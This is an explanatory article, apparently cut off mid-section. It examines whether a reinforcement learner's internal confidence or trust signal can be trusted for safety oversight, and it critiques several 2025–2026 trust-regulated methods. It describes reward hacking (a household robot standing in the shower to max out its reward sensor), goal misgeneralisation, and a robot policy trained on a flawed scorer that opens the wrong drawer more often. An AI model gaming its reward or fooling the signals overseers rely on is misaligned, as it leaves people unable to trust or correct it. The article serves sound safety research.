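# Can a learning agent's confidence in its own learning be trusted as a safety signal?

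## What confidence in one's own learning means

Learning confidence is a learner's estimate of how reliable its current learning process is. In machine learning, it is usually a number that a program computes from its own recent behaviour, such as the size of its prediction errors. Some programs use that number to speed up, slow down or stop their own training. Psychologists study the human counterpart as metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People who run a learning system need to know whether they can use the number as a safety signal, letting the system learn while the number is high and stepping in when it drops.

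*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that learns from a reward sensor, which is meant to give a high reading when the robot has done its job and a low one when it has not. Standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor, so that it gives the maximum reading whenever the robot is there. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is what the robot receives. In the shower, the two differ. If the robot goes on learning, it learns to stand in the shower, but if it stops, it keeps its old habits and misses whatever it could still have learnt in the rest of the house. The robot cannot tell from the readings alone which of them are false. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it might equally suppose that the shower reading is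 right and the reward for baking cakes is false.

A sensor that stops reporting is an easier case, because the gap shows up in the data. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters eight plants and sees its reward only when it asks for monitoring, which carries a small penalty. One version counted missing rewards as zero and came to ask for monitoring all the time. A second version ignored steps with missing rewards and asked whenever it watered a plant. A third estimated the missing rewards from the ones it had seen, soon stopped asking, and performed best. All three could treat the rewards they saw as correct, which the robot in the shower cannot do.

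### The parts of a learning agent

Both robots are reinforcement learning agents. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. An agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. In the standard account, which Murphy (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. To find it, many agents keep a value estimate V(s), a prediction of the total reward that will follow from state s under the current policy. This total usually includes a discount factor γ just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

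The agent corrects this estimate by means of the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is the gap between the return the agent predicted and the reward it then received plus its next prediction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ the state that follows s. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

η is the learning rate. Suppose the robot values the shower at 2, stays in it, gets a reading of 1 and uses a discount factor of 0.9. The new target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the TD error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.08; with a rate of 0.01, it rises to 2.008; and with a rate of zero, the robot learns nothing. The r in the formula is the observed reward, so the robot calculates the update the same way whether or not the sensor works.

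The target includes the agent's own next prediction as well as the observed reward. A TD error therefore measures how much two of the agent's predictions disagree, after accounting for the reward observed between them, rather than how far a prediction is from the true value. Murphy notes that learning from this error still converges on the correct values under the right conditions when the agent stores a separate value for every state, but may diverge when a neural network estimates the values.

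Language models fit the same scheme. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learnt from a large body of text. When developers fine-tune with rewards, the model is the policy, the text it writes is the action, and the reward comes from a program that checks answers, human judgements, or another model that imitates those judgements.

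### Four senses of confidence

The word "confidence" covers at least four different things in this field, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

| Confidence | What it describes | In the household robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In an answer | How probable one belief or output is | The kitchen floor is clean, with probability 0.9 |
| In a piece of evidence | How much weight one observation gets | How far this reading moves the value estimate |
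| In the learning process | How reliable the updates are at present | Whether this week's training is improving the robot's work |
| As stated in words | What the system tells people about any of these | "My training is going well" |

Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, distinguishes the probability a learner gives a statement from the weight it gives a source's report that the statement is true. If the learner starts with probability P and trusts the source to a degree α between 0 and 1, its new probability is (1 − α)P + α, a mixture of the old belief and full acceptance. A learner that starts at 0.9 and trusts its source with α = 0.1 ends at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. Another that starts at 0.1 and trusts its source with α = 0.9 ends at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91. The two are now equally confident in the statement, though the first barely changed its belief and the second reversed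 its view after a single report. Someone who saw only the final probability could not tell how much weight either learner gave its source.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, uses several of these notions together. Suppose it estimates a room's temperature at 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer whose noise also has a variance of 4 reads 24. The filter moves its estimate toward the reading by a fraction K of the difference between them. The best K is the variance of the estimate divided by the sum of both variances, so here K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 22 degrees. If the thermometer's noise variance were 12, K would be 0.25 and the estimate would move only to 21. The variance of the estimate expresses confidence in an answer, the noise variance is a statistical property of the thermometer, and K is the weight that Richardson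 calls the learner's confidence.

The filter's update has the same form as the TD update, which has the learning rate in place of K. But the filter computes K from a known noise level, whereas a reinforcement learner in its simplest form applies one learning rate to everything, so a reading from the shower counts as much as one from the kitchen. Richardson similarly observes that when a neural network's training examples have no confidence labels, choosing a learning rate gives them all the same default trust, and the number of copies of an example in the data becomes its weight in practice. He also points out that accepting evidence with full confidence is irreversible, because the learner cannot recover its earlier belief from the result.

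Weight does not always depend on accuracy either. In Richardson's example, a firm trains a program to screen job applications and wants to discriminate less than it used to. The firm should give its past hiring decisions a low weight, even if the records are perfectly accurate, because it does not want its new practice to follow them.

Confidence in the learning process concerns the whole procedure that turns readings into new estimates. A sound procedure may give one reading very little weight, as the Kalman filter does with a bad thermometer, and a faulty procedure can mishandle true readings, for instance when its learning rate is so high that every update overshoots. Some designs store learning confidence in a trust variable, a number inside the learner that scales its updates. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) applies one to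 the learning rate as a whole, while *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each experience its own weight. Stated confidence is further removed from the learning process, because when a language model writes "I am 90 percent sure", that text may not match anything a researcher could read from its internals.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal of learning confidence can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely the signal's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated signal reads 0.7, things go well 70 percent of the time. Discrimination is how well the signal separates good cases from bad ones, regardless of its scale.

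Suppose a robot makes 100 updates, of which 70 improve its behaviour and 30 damage it, and its learning confidence is 0.7 before each one. The signal is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate between good and bad updates, so an engineer couldn't use it to block the 30 damaging ones. If the signal had been 0.52 before each good update and 0.51 before each bad one, it would have been poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.515 would have caught every bad update. Discrimination is more urgent than calibration for deciding when to stop a learner, but calibration matters once someone has to weigh the downsides of stopping against the risk of continuing.

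Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn good case scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The constant signal above scores 0.5 because every pair ties.

A high overall AUROC can hide a failure on the cases that matter most. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's work from camera images, on a task in which a robot arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer's scores separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of .850, but separated successes from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only .539. The overall AUROC is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is, and only about a sixth of the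 failures involved the wrong drawer. For the remaining failures, in most of which the arm had made little progress, the AUROC works out at about .91. Robometer scores the robot from outside and does not measure learning confidence, but the averaging works the same way for any signal, including one that a learner computes about itself.

### Reading a signal and acting on it

The same number can serve as a monitor, which people or programs only read, or as a control signal, which changes what the system does. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort inputs into ten classes and gave it systematically wrong labels for two of the classes during the first 30 percent of training. They logged the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, and used it only as a monitor. Entropy distinguished the misleading phase from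 the clean one with an AUROC of 0.81, although its calibration was imperfect. Part of that separation may reflect how long the network had been training, because all the wrong labels came early, when a new network's entropy tends to fall anyway. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, they used a trust variable as a control signal by letting it scale the updates.

The change of role matters because a control signal affects the data from which the system will compute its next value. A cautious robot that learns less also behaves differently, visits other rooms and collects other readings. Training a system to raise the signal increases this effect, because the system then searches for whatever behaviour scores well. Reward classifiers, programs that use sensor data to detect whether a robot has succeeded, illustrate the scale of the problem. According to *Real-world Reinforcement Learning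 from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a classifier with up to 95 percent precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once a robot is learning in the real world, so the researchers kept retraining it on corrected labels. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains more generally that optimisation drives a policy into new states and towards shortcuts that the existing records did not contain.

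### Error and harm

An agent's confidence in its own learning is mainly about whether its estimates are getting better. It doesn't show whether the agent will cause harm, because a learner can become very competent at pursuing the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a game in which the coin is always in the same place. When the researchers move the coin, the agent avoids the obstacles as skilfully as before but goes to the wrong spot. The paper suggests that this may be more dangerous than plain incompetence, since a capable agent can reach much worse states than a clumsy one.

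Better learning can even make an agent do more harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts the reward that will follow. If the reward predictions are systematically biased, improving the predictions of results makes the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A confidence signal could accurately reflect that improvement while the agent became more harmful.

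In the drawer experiment, someone who watched only the success rate would have concluded that learning was going well, even though the robot was opening the wrong drawer more often. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the robot's policy on Robometer's scores, its success rate in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the share of attempts in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. On a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition, Robometer training raised success from 10.8 to 17.5 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. Most early attempts achieved little and scored low, while opening any drawer scored as progress, so training replaced weak attempts with openings of both the right and the wrong drawer.

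### The argument in five premises

An internal signal is attractive because it is available when outside checks are not. Zhang and colleagues stress that their self-doubt method needs no external annotations and no assumptions about how rewards go wrong, so it would suit deployments where nobody can verify the feedback. They also argue that a learner should regulate whether it learns, not only how. Getting from these claims to a safety signal that people can trust requires five premises.

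1. The signal tracks good learning. It is high when updates improve the system and low when they do not. For safety, "improve" has to refer to what people want from the system, and not just to a better fit with the rewards it observes.
2. A learner can detect bad learning from the inside. Its own predictions, errors and changes of policy contain enough information to tell sound experience from misleading experience. In the robot's case, something in its records would have to mark the shower out from the kitchen.
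3. The signal keeps its meaning when the system acts on it, and when training optimises it. High confidence still indicates good learning after the system has adapted to the signal.
4. Nobody can move the signal at will. Neither an outsider who chooses some of the data nor the system itself can raise or lower it without a matching change in the quality of learning, or spoil the learning while the signal stays put.
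5. The system's reports express the signal. When it tells people that its learning is going well or badly, the statement follows from the internal estimate.

Which parts of this argument matter depends on how the confidence number is used. An engineer who monitors it and makes her own decisions needs it to track good learning, draw on real information from inside the learner, and be hard to manipulate. If the system uses the number to set its own learning rate, the number must also keep the same meaning when used that way. The premise about reports matters when people rely on what the system tells them, as most users of a language model would have to because they can't access its internals.

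## Trust variables that control a learner's updates

The self-doubt method of Zhang, Su and Li uses a trust variable called meta-trust. The corresponding variable in the Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework of Zhang and colleagues is experience trust, which weights individual experiences. Both groups tested their designs on the same simulated robot while giving it some false rewards.

### How the self-doubt method works

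The self-doubt method runs beside an ordinary reinforcement learner and repeats five steps during training:

1. It computes VPES (Value Prediction Error Stability), the variance of recent TD errors. Despite the name, a high VPES means unstable learning.
2. It updates a moving average of VPES, which serves as the standard of comparison.
3. It raises trust by 0.02 if VPES is below this average and lowers it by 0.05 if VPES is above it. Trust always stays between 0 and 1.
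4. It converts trust into a scale that multiplies the learning rate.
5. It applies a fail-safe cap, which keeps the scale from amplifying updates when learning looks unreliable.

Variance measures how much the errors differ from one another, not how large they are. TD errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a variance of 1. Four errors of 5 have a variance of 0, although the predictions are five times as far from their targets.

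Zhang, Su and Li do not specify the function in step 4, which determines how much a loss of trust slows learning. A trust of 0 would stop learning altogether if the scale equals trust, but would only halve the learning rate if the scale is 0.5 plus half of trust. The cap forbids amplification but doesn't require a reduction, so even a scale fixed at 1, which leaves the learner unchanged, would satisfy it. In the training run they plot, the scale dropped along with trust after spikes in VPES and later recovered, so their program must have slowed learning, but anyone rebuilding it would have to guess by how much.

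### When trust rises and falls

The two step sizes determine how often VPES has to be low for trust to hold its level. Let p be the share of updates in which VPES lies below its average. Trust gains 0.02 in each of those updates and loses 0.05 in each of the others, so it breaks even when

0.02p = 0.05(1 − p)

This gives p = 5/7, or about 71 percent. In every seven updates, the five good ones together add 0.10 and the two bad ones subtract the same amount.

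A learner that has settled down will usually fall short of this threshold. If its VPES varies evenly around a stable average, it is below that average half of the time, and trust drops by 0.015 per update on average, falling from 1 to 0 in about 67 updates. Variances often have occasional spikes that pull the average above the typical value, which helps a little because more than half of the values then lie below the average. In an exponential distribution, a common model of such skewed data, 63 percent of values lie below the mean, which is still too few.

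Trust rises while VPES keeps falling, because the moving average of VPES lags behind and so stays above it. The rule therefore responds to whether VPES is rising or falling, and hardly at all to its level. Suppose one robot's VPES falls steadily from 100 to 50 over 50 updates, while another's varies evenly around 1. The first robot's predictions are far less steady throughout, yet its trust can climb from 0 to 1 while the second robot's trust falls toward 0.

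A lasting sensor fault has a similar effect. When the fault begins, VPES jumps and trust drops. Once the average has caught up, VPES is compared with the disturbed level, and trust moves as it did before the fault.

The start of training brings another difficulty if the average begins at zero and trust at 0.5. Write β for the share of the old average that each update keeps, and suppose that VPES has the same value v every time. After n updates the average is

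m = (1 − βⁿ)v

which is always below v. VPES is perfectly steady, but it exceeds its average at every comparison, so trust loses 0.05 each time and reaches 0 after ten updates. It stays there for as long as VPES is constant. If a trust of 0 also stops learning, the stop can sustain itself, because the value estimates no longer change and nothing in the learner's own progress can bring VPES down. Starting the average at the first observed VPES would remove this particular fault.

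Zhang, Su and Li claim that the unequal step sizes prevent stagnation at low trust. They say that trust collapsed and stayed low under the symmetric rule they used for comparison, which moves trust by 0.03 in either direction. The arithmetic gives the opposite ranking. The symmetric rule breaks even when VPES is below its average 50 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the asymmetric rule. At 60 percent, trust gains 0.006 per update on average under the symmetric rule and loses 0.008 under the asymmetric one. Climbing from 0 to 0.5 takes at least 17 updates under the symmetric rule and 25 under the asymmetric one.

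A good argument for losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly is that learning from false rewards may do more harm than a delay. But this caution also makes stagnation more likely. In the experiment, the asymmetric version earned a higher average return than the symmetric one (61.6 against 29.6) and had one late failure instead of two, but its worst run was worse (−26.3 against −10.0). The symmetric version might have stagnated because of the function from trust to learning rate, which is unspecified, or by chance, since each average covers only five runs.

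### Experiments with the self-doubt method

The main experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. The basic learner was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. For the first version of their paper, Zhang, Su and Li corrupted rewards with probability 0.5 and trained each kind of agent five times from different random seeds. They counted a run as a late failure if its return stayed below zero in the final evaluation phase. They also reported the average of the worst 20 percent of runs, which with five runs is the worst run.

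| Agent | Average final return | Worst run | Late failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | −6.3 | −15.9 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO with a scheduled learning rate | 13.4 | −5.8 | 2 of 5 |
| PPO with an adaptive learning rate | 29.5 | −6.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Suppression only | −43.9 | −242.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Self-doubt with recovery | 61.6 | −26.3 | 1 of 5 |

Zhang, Su and Li describe this as a 50 percent cut in late failures compared with the strongest baseline, PPO with an adaptive learning rate. The self-doubt agent failed in one run and the baseline in two. If both agents had the same 30 percent chance of failing in any run, the self-doubt agent would still have fewer failures about 36 percent of the time. The average returns don't show which agent is better either, because individual runs differ so much that the gap of 32 between the two agents has a standard error of about 53. Zhang, Su and Li add that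 the ranking of the methods held when they resampled their runs, but resampling cannot make up for having only five runs.

All three baselines had a better worst run than the self-doubt agent, even though the paper recommends its method mainly as protection against bad outcomes. The paper concedes that some baselines may do better on this measure and attributes the difference to a deliberate preference for caution. Returns were also low for every agent in the table, and probably none had learnt to run well. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, plain PPO reached about 805 on the same robot, though only 30 percent of its rewards were false.

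The suppression-only agent, which could lose trust but not regain it, did worse on average than plain PPO. Most of the gap came from one of its five runs, which ended at −242, while the other four averaged about 6. One explanation is that an agent that stops learning is stuck with its current policy, even if that policy is bad. An engineer who uses learning confidence only to slow a learner down should expect the same problem.

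In another comparison, the benefit of trust control depended on the kind of noise. When the noise was constant, the agent with trust control earned less on average than the agent without it (88.5 against 127.4) and had more late failures (two against one). When the probability of corruption rose from 0.2 to 0.6 during training, the agent with trust control earned slightly more on average (21.4 against 18.6), had a much better worst run (−0.04 against −41.7), and had fewer late failures (one against two).

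Zhang, Su and Li conclude that trust control stabilises learning when conditions get worse and may reduce performance somewhat when they don't. Their conclusion fits this comparison but is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, where the corruption was also constant and they credited trust control with the gain. They also report no late failures in two other simulated environments, but they list no baseline for these, so the results may only mean that the tasks were easier.

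In the revised version of the paper, the controller responds to drops in return (the total reward of an episode) instead of TD errors. It did better than its baseline at 13 of 23 checkpoints and worse at 10. A fair coin tossed 23 times gives a split at least this uneven about 68 percent of the time, so the result is compatible with a controller that has no effect. That calculation treats the checkpoints as independent. If several come from the same training run, they contain even less information.

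The revised experiments don't test VPES, so they cannot support the original rule. The new signal also depends more directly on the rewards. If someone measures the return with a reliable instrument, a drop is informative, but the confidence signal then relies on a check from outside the learner. If the learner adds up the rewards it observes, a false reward can raise the total, as it would for the household robot when it stood in the shower.

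### Weighing experiences one by one

The self-doubt method slows all learning at once. If false readings in the bathroom lowered a household robot's trust, it would also learn less from true readings in the kitchen. Zhang and colleagues' Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework is meant to reduce the influence of only the false readings. A monitor records how the learner's behaviour changes, a trust estimator turns these records into weights, and a regulator applies the weights to the updates.

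For the state in each experience, the monitor computes three descriptors over the last 50 updates:

- Policy drift is the amount by which the policy's action probabilities change from one update to the next.
- Action consensus is how consistently the policy prefers the same action over time.
- Entropy variance is how much the policy's uncertainty about its action fluctuates.

Zhang and colleagues assume that sound experience makes the policy settle, while misleading experience keeps pushing it in conflicting directions. They test this assumption and do not claim that it holds everywhere.

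Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator fits a Gaussian mixture with two components, a statistical model that describes the data as two overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The cluster with the steadier descriptors counts as stable. The weight w(u) of an experience u is the probability that it belongs to this cluster, and the regulator multiplies the experience's contribution to the training loss by it:

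L = E[w(u) · L(u)]

Suppose the estimator used policy drift alone and found two equally common clusters, centred on 0.02 and 0.06, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. An experience with a drift of 0.03 would get a weight of 0.98. At 0.04, halfway between the clusters, the weight would be 0.5, and at 0.05 it would be 0.02. The weights change gradually with the evidence. Because the estimator keeps recomputing them, an experience that loses influence early in training can regain it.

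However, the weights only rank experiences relative to each other. A mixture with two components splits any set of experiences into two clusters, even if all of them are sound or all are misleading. If every reward is true, experiences from states where the policy is still changing may get low weights simply because the robot is learning something new there. The steadier experiences would get high weights even if every reward were false. High experience trust therefore means "steadier than the rest", and using it as a safety signal would require separate evidence that the steadier cluster is the sound one.

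Zhang and colleagues tracked trust over time while training on the HalfCheetah task with true rewards, then corrupted ones, then true ones again. During the corrupted phase, they replaced each reward, with probability 0.3, by a random number between −1 and 1. Average trust fell, levelled off above zero, and recovered gradually once the rewards were true again. In a separate experiment, they added zero-mean noise to the rewards, and trust settled at a moderate to high level. They conclude that the method can distinguish misleading feedback from merely noisy feedback.

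The corruption they used doesn't quite support this conclusion. The random replacements average zero, so for a true reward r, the average observed reward is

0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r

The corruption shrinks the reward and adds noise to it, but because HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, the policy that earns the most true reward still earns the most observed reward on average. The fall in trust shows that the descriptors respond to this kind of disturbance, but not whether they would respond to rewards that consistently favour the wrong behaviour. The researchers came closer to testing this when they inverted the rewards early in training, and there too trust was low at first and rose later.

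### Results under random and state-dependent corruption

The performance tests compared plain PPO with PPO plus experience trust over 300,000 steps and five seeds. With random corruption at a probability of 0.3, the average return was 804.6 for plain PPO and 854.4 with experience trust, a gain of about 6 percent. If the standard deviations, 136.6 and 103.3, describe the spread across seeds, the gain is smaller than its standard error. The worst case improved much more, from 383.1 to 633.5.

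Those worst cases cannot come from the same five scores as the averages. The lowest of any five numbers is at most 1.79 standard deviations below their mean, but 383.1 is 3.1 standard deviations below. The worst cases may come from individual evaluations late in training. It also isn't clear what the standard deviations measure, because Zhang and colleagues describe the same figures once as results at the final evaluation and once as results over the last ten evaluations.

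The simplest version of the method, which used policy drift as its only descriptor, was the steadiest. Its average return was 836.5 and its worst was 710.7, which was better than the worst return of the version that added entropy variance. The weights worked best when applied only to policy updates. Applying them to the value estimates as well made learning unstable. Recomputing trust too often made it erratic, while waiting too long made it adapt too slowly.

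Experience trust helped far more when the corruption depended on the robot's state. The researchers again replaced rewards with probability 0.3, but only while the robot was in a predefined region of states. Plain PPO earned 1,054.0 on average (standard deviation 181.6), and PPO with experience trust earned 1,914.3 (standard deviation 158.4), a gain of 82 percent. This is the strongest result for either of the two designs. It is also the more relevant test, because false rewards in one region can make that region look better or worse than it is, as the shower does for the household robot.

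The test doesn't show whether the descriptors would detect a reward that is false in the same way every time, like the shower's reading. Inside the region, about 70 percent of the rewards were still true and the false ones were random, so the same behaviour earned different rewards on different occasions, which is the kind of inconsistency the descriptors should detect. The comparison also doesn't show that the right experiences got the low weights. Any uneven weighting might have helped, and a control run with the same weights shuffled among the experiences would test that.

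Zhang and colleagues report similar improvements for a simulated walking robot and for a robot arm that pushes objects, but they give no figures for these. They do not claim that internal signals would be enough against an adversary who adapts to the learner, because the learner's behaviour might then contain no usable information about which experiences are credible.

### Later trust-regulated learners

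No independent group appears to have replicated either method. Other researchers have built trust variables into different kinds of learner, and their designs help show which parts of the idea matter.

Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026), in *CADENT*, use trust to decide how much a student agent should rely on a teacher that has already learnt a similar task. Like Zhang, Su and Li, they compute it from TD errors, but they use the size of the errors and keep a separate record for every pair of state and action. A tracker V averages the absolute errors, and trust is

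ω = 1 / (1 + exp(k(V − θ)))

where θ is a fixed threshold and k sets how sharply trust changes around it. The student's update is ω times its own TD error plus (1 − ω) times the teacher's guidance. Because the threshold is fixed, large errors keep trust low for as long as they last, whereas a moving average would get used to them. Low trust also has a different consequence. The student still learns, but mostly from the teacher.

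The tracker's starting value is a problem here too. It is zero, so trust starts at its maximum, which is 0.993 if k is 10 and θ is 0.5. The student's value estimates also start at zero. In a task with rare rewards, its TD error is then 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0 until it finds a reward or learns from the teacher's guidance. Trust in its own experience is therefore highest where it has learnt nothing. Alinejad and colleagues describe the opposite, in which large early errors keep trust low and the teacher dominates.

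They nevertheless report a gain of 40 to 60 percent in sample efficiency over their baselines, averaged over five runs. When they fixed trust at 0.5 in one task, the student learnt quickly at first but ended with a worse policy. This suggests that a changing balance between student and teacher is better than a constant one. It doesn't show that the balance has to depend on TD errors, because gradually shifting control from teacher to student on a preset schedule might have worked as well.

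Some designers set trust by a timetable. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes language agents that get part of their training reward from guidance they generate themselves. A "trust schedule" raises the weight of this internal reward from 0 to 1 and later lowers it back to 0, so that only the environment's reward shapes the final policy. Otherwise, the internal reward would bias the agent away from its real task. The stated principle is that trust follows competence, but the weight depends on the stage of training, not on a measurement of the agent's competence.

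*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (Vicco Zarate and Vicco, 2026) describes a system that responds to trouble in the opposite way from the self-doubt method. The system evolves a population of small neural networks and gives each one a trust score, a running average of its recent returns. A failure signal compares the latest return with the last 100, and ranges from 0.1 for a return at or above the 90th percentile to 1 for the worst return so far. This signal also sets how far the trust score moves toward the latest return, so the worst episode replaces the old score completely, while an excellent one moves it only a tenth of the way.

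When returns drop, the system tests more networks, tests them for longer and makes larger mutations. In 30 repetitions of a task where a cart must balance a pole under changing physics, the complete system succeeded 83.2 percent of the time across five test environments, though it adapted more slowly than PPO.

Both responses make sense under their designers' assumptions. Vicco Zarate and Vicco assume that the reward function stays the same and only the physics changes, so a bad return means the agent has to adapt to the change. Zhang, Su and Li assume that the rewards may be false, so instability is a reason to learn less. A sudden rise in prediction errors can have either cause. Whether the learner speeds up or slows down depends on what its designers assumed about the environment, and the trust variable can't correct a wrong assumption.

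Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, move away from errors and returns altogether. Their agent has a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen after each action, and it trains partly on sequences that the model imagines. For every predicted step, the network also produces an amount of evidence S, which the researchers train to reflect how much experience supports that combination of state and action. Doubt is

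u = W / (W + S)

where W is a constant, set to 2 in most of their models. An evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, the lowest value they allow, and an evidence of 2 gives a doubt of 0.5. Trust in a step is 1 minus the doubt, rescaled so that the lowest doubt gives a trust of 1.

The agent multiplies trust along an imagined sequence because each step builds on the one before. Three steps with a trust of 0.9 each have a combined trust of 0.729. When trust is low, the agent relies less on imagined rewards further ahead and more on its existing value estimates.

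In one test, Wen and colleagues opened a maze room that had been closed during training and checked whether various signals could distinguish the new views from familiar ones. Their doubt signal reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.96 on four different world models. The entropy of the predictions scored below 0.5 on three of the four, which means that entropy usually made the new room look more familiar than the old ones. Disagreement among three separately trained copies, which they tested on only one world model, scored 0.21. The new room had familiar-looking walls, so the models made confident predictions about a place they had never seen.

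Acting on the signal also helped, though the effect was modest in the best-controlled comparison. In Crafter, a survival game, one agent chose among the same imagined futures with and without trust. Over 50 seeds, trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps (p = 0.041). An agent trained with the whole method reached a return of 8 after 350,000 steps, whereas the original agent needed 960,000. That larger difference can't be attributed to trust alone, because the method also changes how the world model makes and updates its predictions.

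Wen and colleagues tested unfamiliar situations and disturbed actions, but the rewards in their tests were true. The evidence behind the trust variable accumulates with experience, whatever the reward. A household robot that had stood in the shower hundreds of times would have ample evidence about what happens there, so its trust would be high. The doubt applies to predicted states, while a separate part of the model predicts rewards. A false reward reading would therefore enter the robot's plans without being marked as doubtful.

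## Consistent learning and correct learning

Meta-trust and experience trust both measure consistency, the agreement of a learner's outputs or errors with one another. Anyone who uses them as safety signals assumes that consistent learning is usually correct learning. Three kinds of consistency matter here, and each can be high while the learner is wrong:

- Stability over time means that a learner's errors or behaviour change little from one update to the next. VPES measures it. A household robot that gets the maximum reading every time it stands in the shower will soon have very stable errors.
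- Agreement across samples means that one model gives the same answer again and again. A language model can repeat the same wrong date a hundred times.
- Agreement across models means that separately trained models give the same answer. If they all learnt from the same mistaken article, they will agree on the mistake.

### Inverting every reward

A learner whose rewards are all inverted can have the same VPES as one whose rewards are all true. Suppose two copies of a learner go through the same states in the same order and take the same actions. One copy receives the true rewards r, and the other receives −r. Both store a separate value for every state, starting at zero.

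Write V for the estimates of the copy with true rewards and U for those of the copy with inverted rewards. At the start U = −V, because both are zero. While that holds, the TD error of the inverted copy is

δ′ = −r + γU(s′) − U(s) = −(r + γV(s′) − V(s)) = −δ

Its new estimate is

U(s) + ηδ′ = −(V(s) + ηδ)

so U is still exactly −V after the update, and the argument repeats at the next step. If the robot twice earns a reward of 1 for finishing a chore, and the episode ends there, its TD errors with a learning rate of 0.1 are 1 and 0.9. The inverted copy's errors are −1 and −0.9. Both pairs have a variance of 0.0025.

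Changing the sign of a set of numbers does not change its variance. The two copies therefore have the same VPES, moving average and meta-trust throughout. Their learning rates also stay equal, so this holds even when trust controls the updates. But the inverted copy ranks everything backwards, so a robot that used that copy's values to choose actions would prefer the ones it should avoid most.

The same proof works for linear value estimates, which are weighted sums of the state's features. One copy's weights are always the negative of the other's. If both copies instead start from the same non-zero values and keep a fixed learning rate, their errors differ at first. But the sum V + U changes as if every reward were zero, so it shrinks towards zero wherever learning converges, and so does the difference between the two VPES curves.

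A neural network breaks the exact symmetry because its first predictions are rarely zero, but a common design restores the symmetry on average. In this design, a separate value network ends in a linear layer, and any set of starting weights for that layer is as likely as its negative. If we repeat a training run with the signs of the rewards and of those starting weights flipped, the two sign changes cancel in the updates to the earlier layers. The last layer's weights remain the negatives of those in the original run, and the TD errors again differ only in sign. Over many random seeds, VPES therefore has the same distribution under true and inverted rewards, so an engineer couldn't use it to tell which runs had inverted rewards.

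All of this assumes a fixed stream of experience. An agent that acts on what it learns will soon visit different states if its rewards are inverted. Its VPES may then differ from the correctly rewarded agent's, but it needn't be higher. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each chore and 0 otherwise. With inverted rewards, it receives −1 for each chore, so it learns to do nothing. Its reward is then 0 at every step, and its VPES can be lower than that of a robot that does its chores and receives rewards at irregular intervals.

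### A sensor stuck at one value

A stuck sensor can make meta-trust rise. Suppose the household robot's sensor reads 1 in every room and the discount factor is 0.9. Every value estimate moves towards 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. As the estimates approach 10, the TD errors shrink almost to zero, and so does VPES. While VPES is falling, it stays below its moving average, so trust rises by 0.02 at each update. If trust starts at 0.5, it reaches 1 after 25 updates. By then the robot expects the same return everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer cleaning the kitchen to doing anything else.

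Meta-trust falls only in the special case where the sensor has read 0 from the start and all values begin at 0. VPES and its average are then both 0, and because meta-trust rises only when VPES is strictly below the average, each tie lowers it by 0.05. A sensor stuck at 1 is just as useless, but meta-trust rises.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the self-doubt method with an agent that schedules machine maintenance and receives false rewards from faulty sensors. They say the agent learns cautiously while the readings are inconsistent and resumes full learning when the readings return to a stable pattern. But a stuck sensor also gives stable readings, so the agent could resume full learning while its rewards are still false. In the Monitor-Trust-Regulator paper, Zhang and colleagues come close to this objection when they describe a noisy world as high in variance but unbiased, and systematically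 false feedback as low in variance but biased. If so, a confidence signal that rises as variance falls would be higher for the false feedback than for the noisy world.

### False labels that are easy to learn

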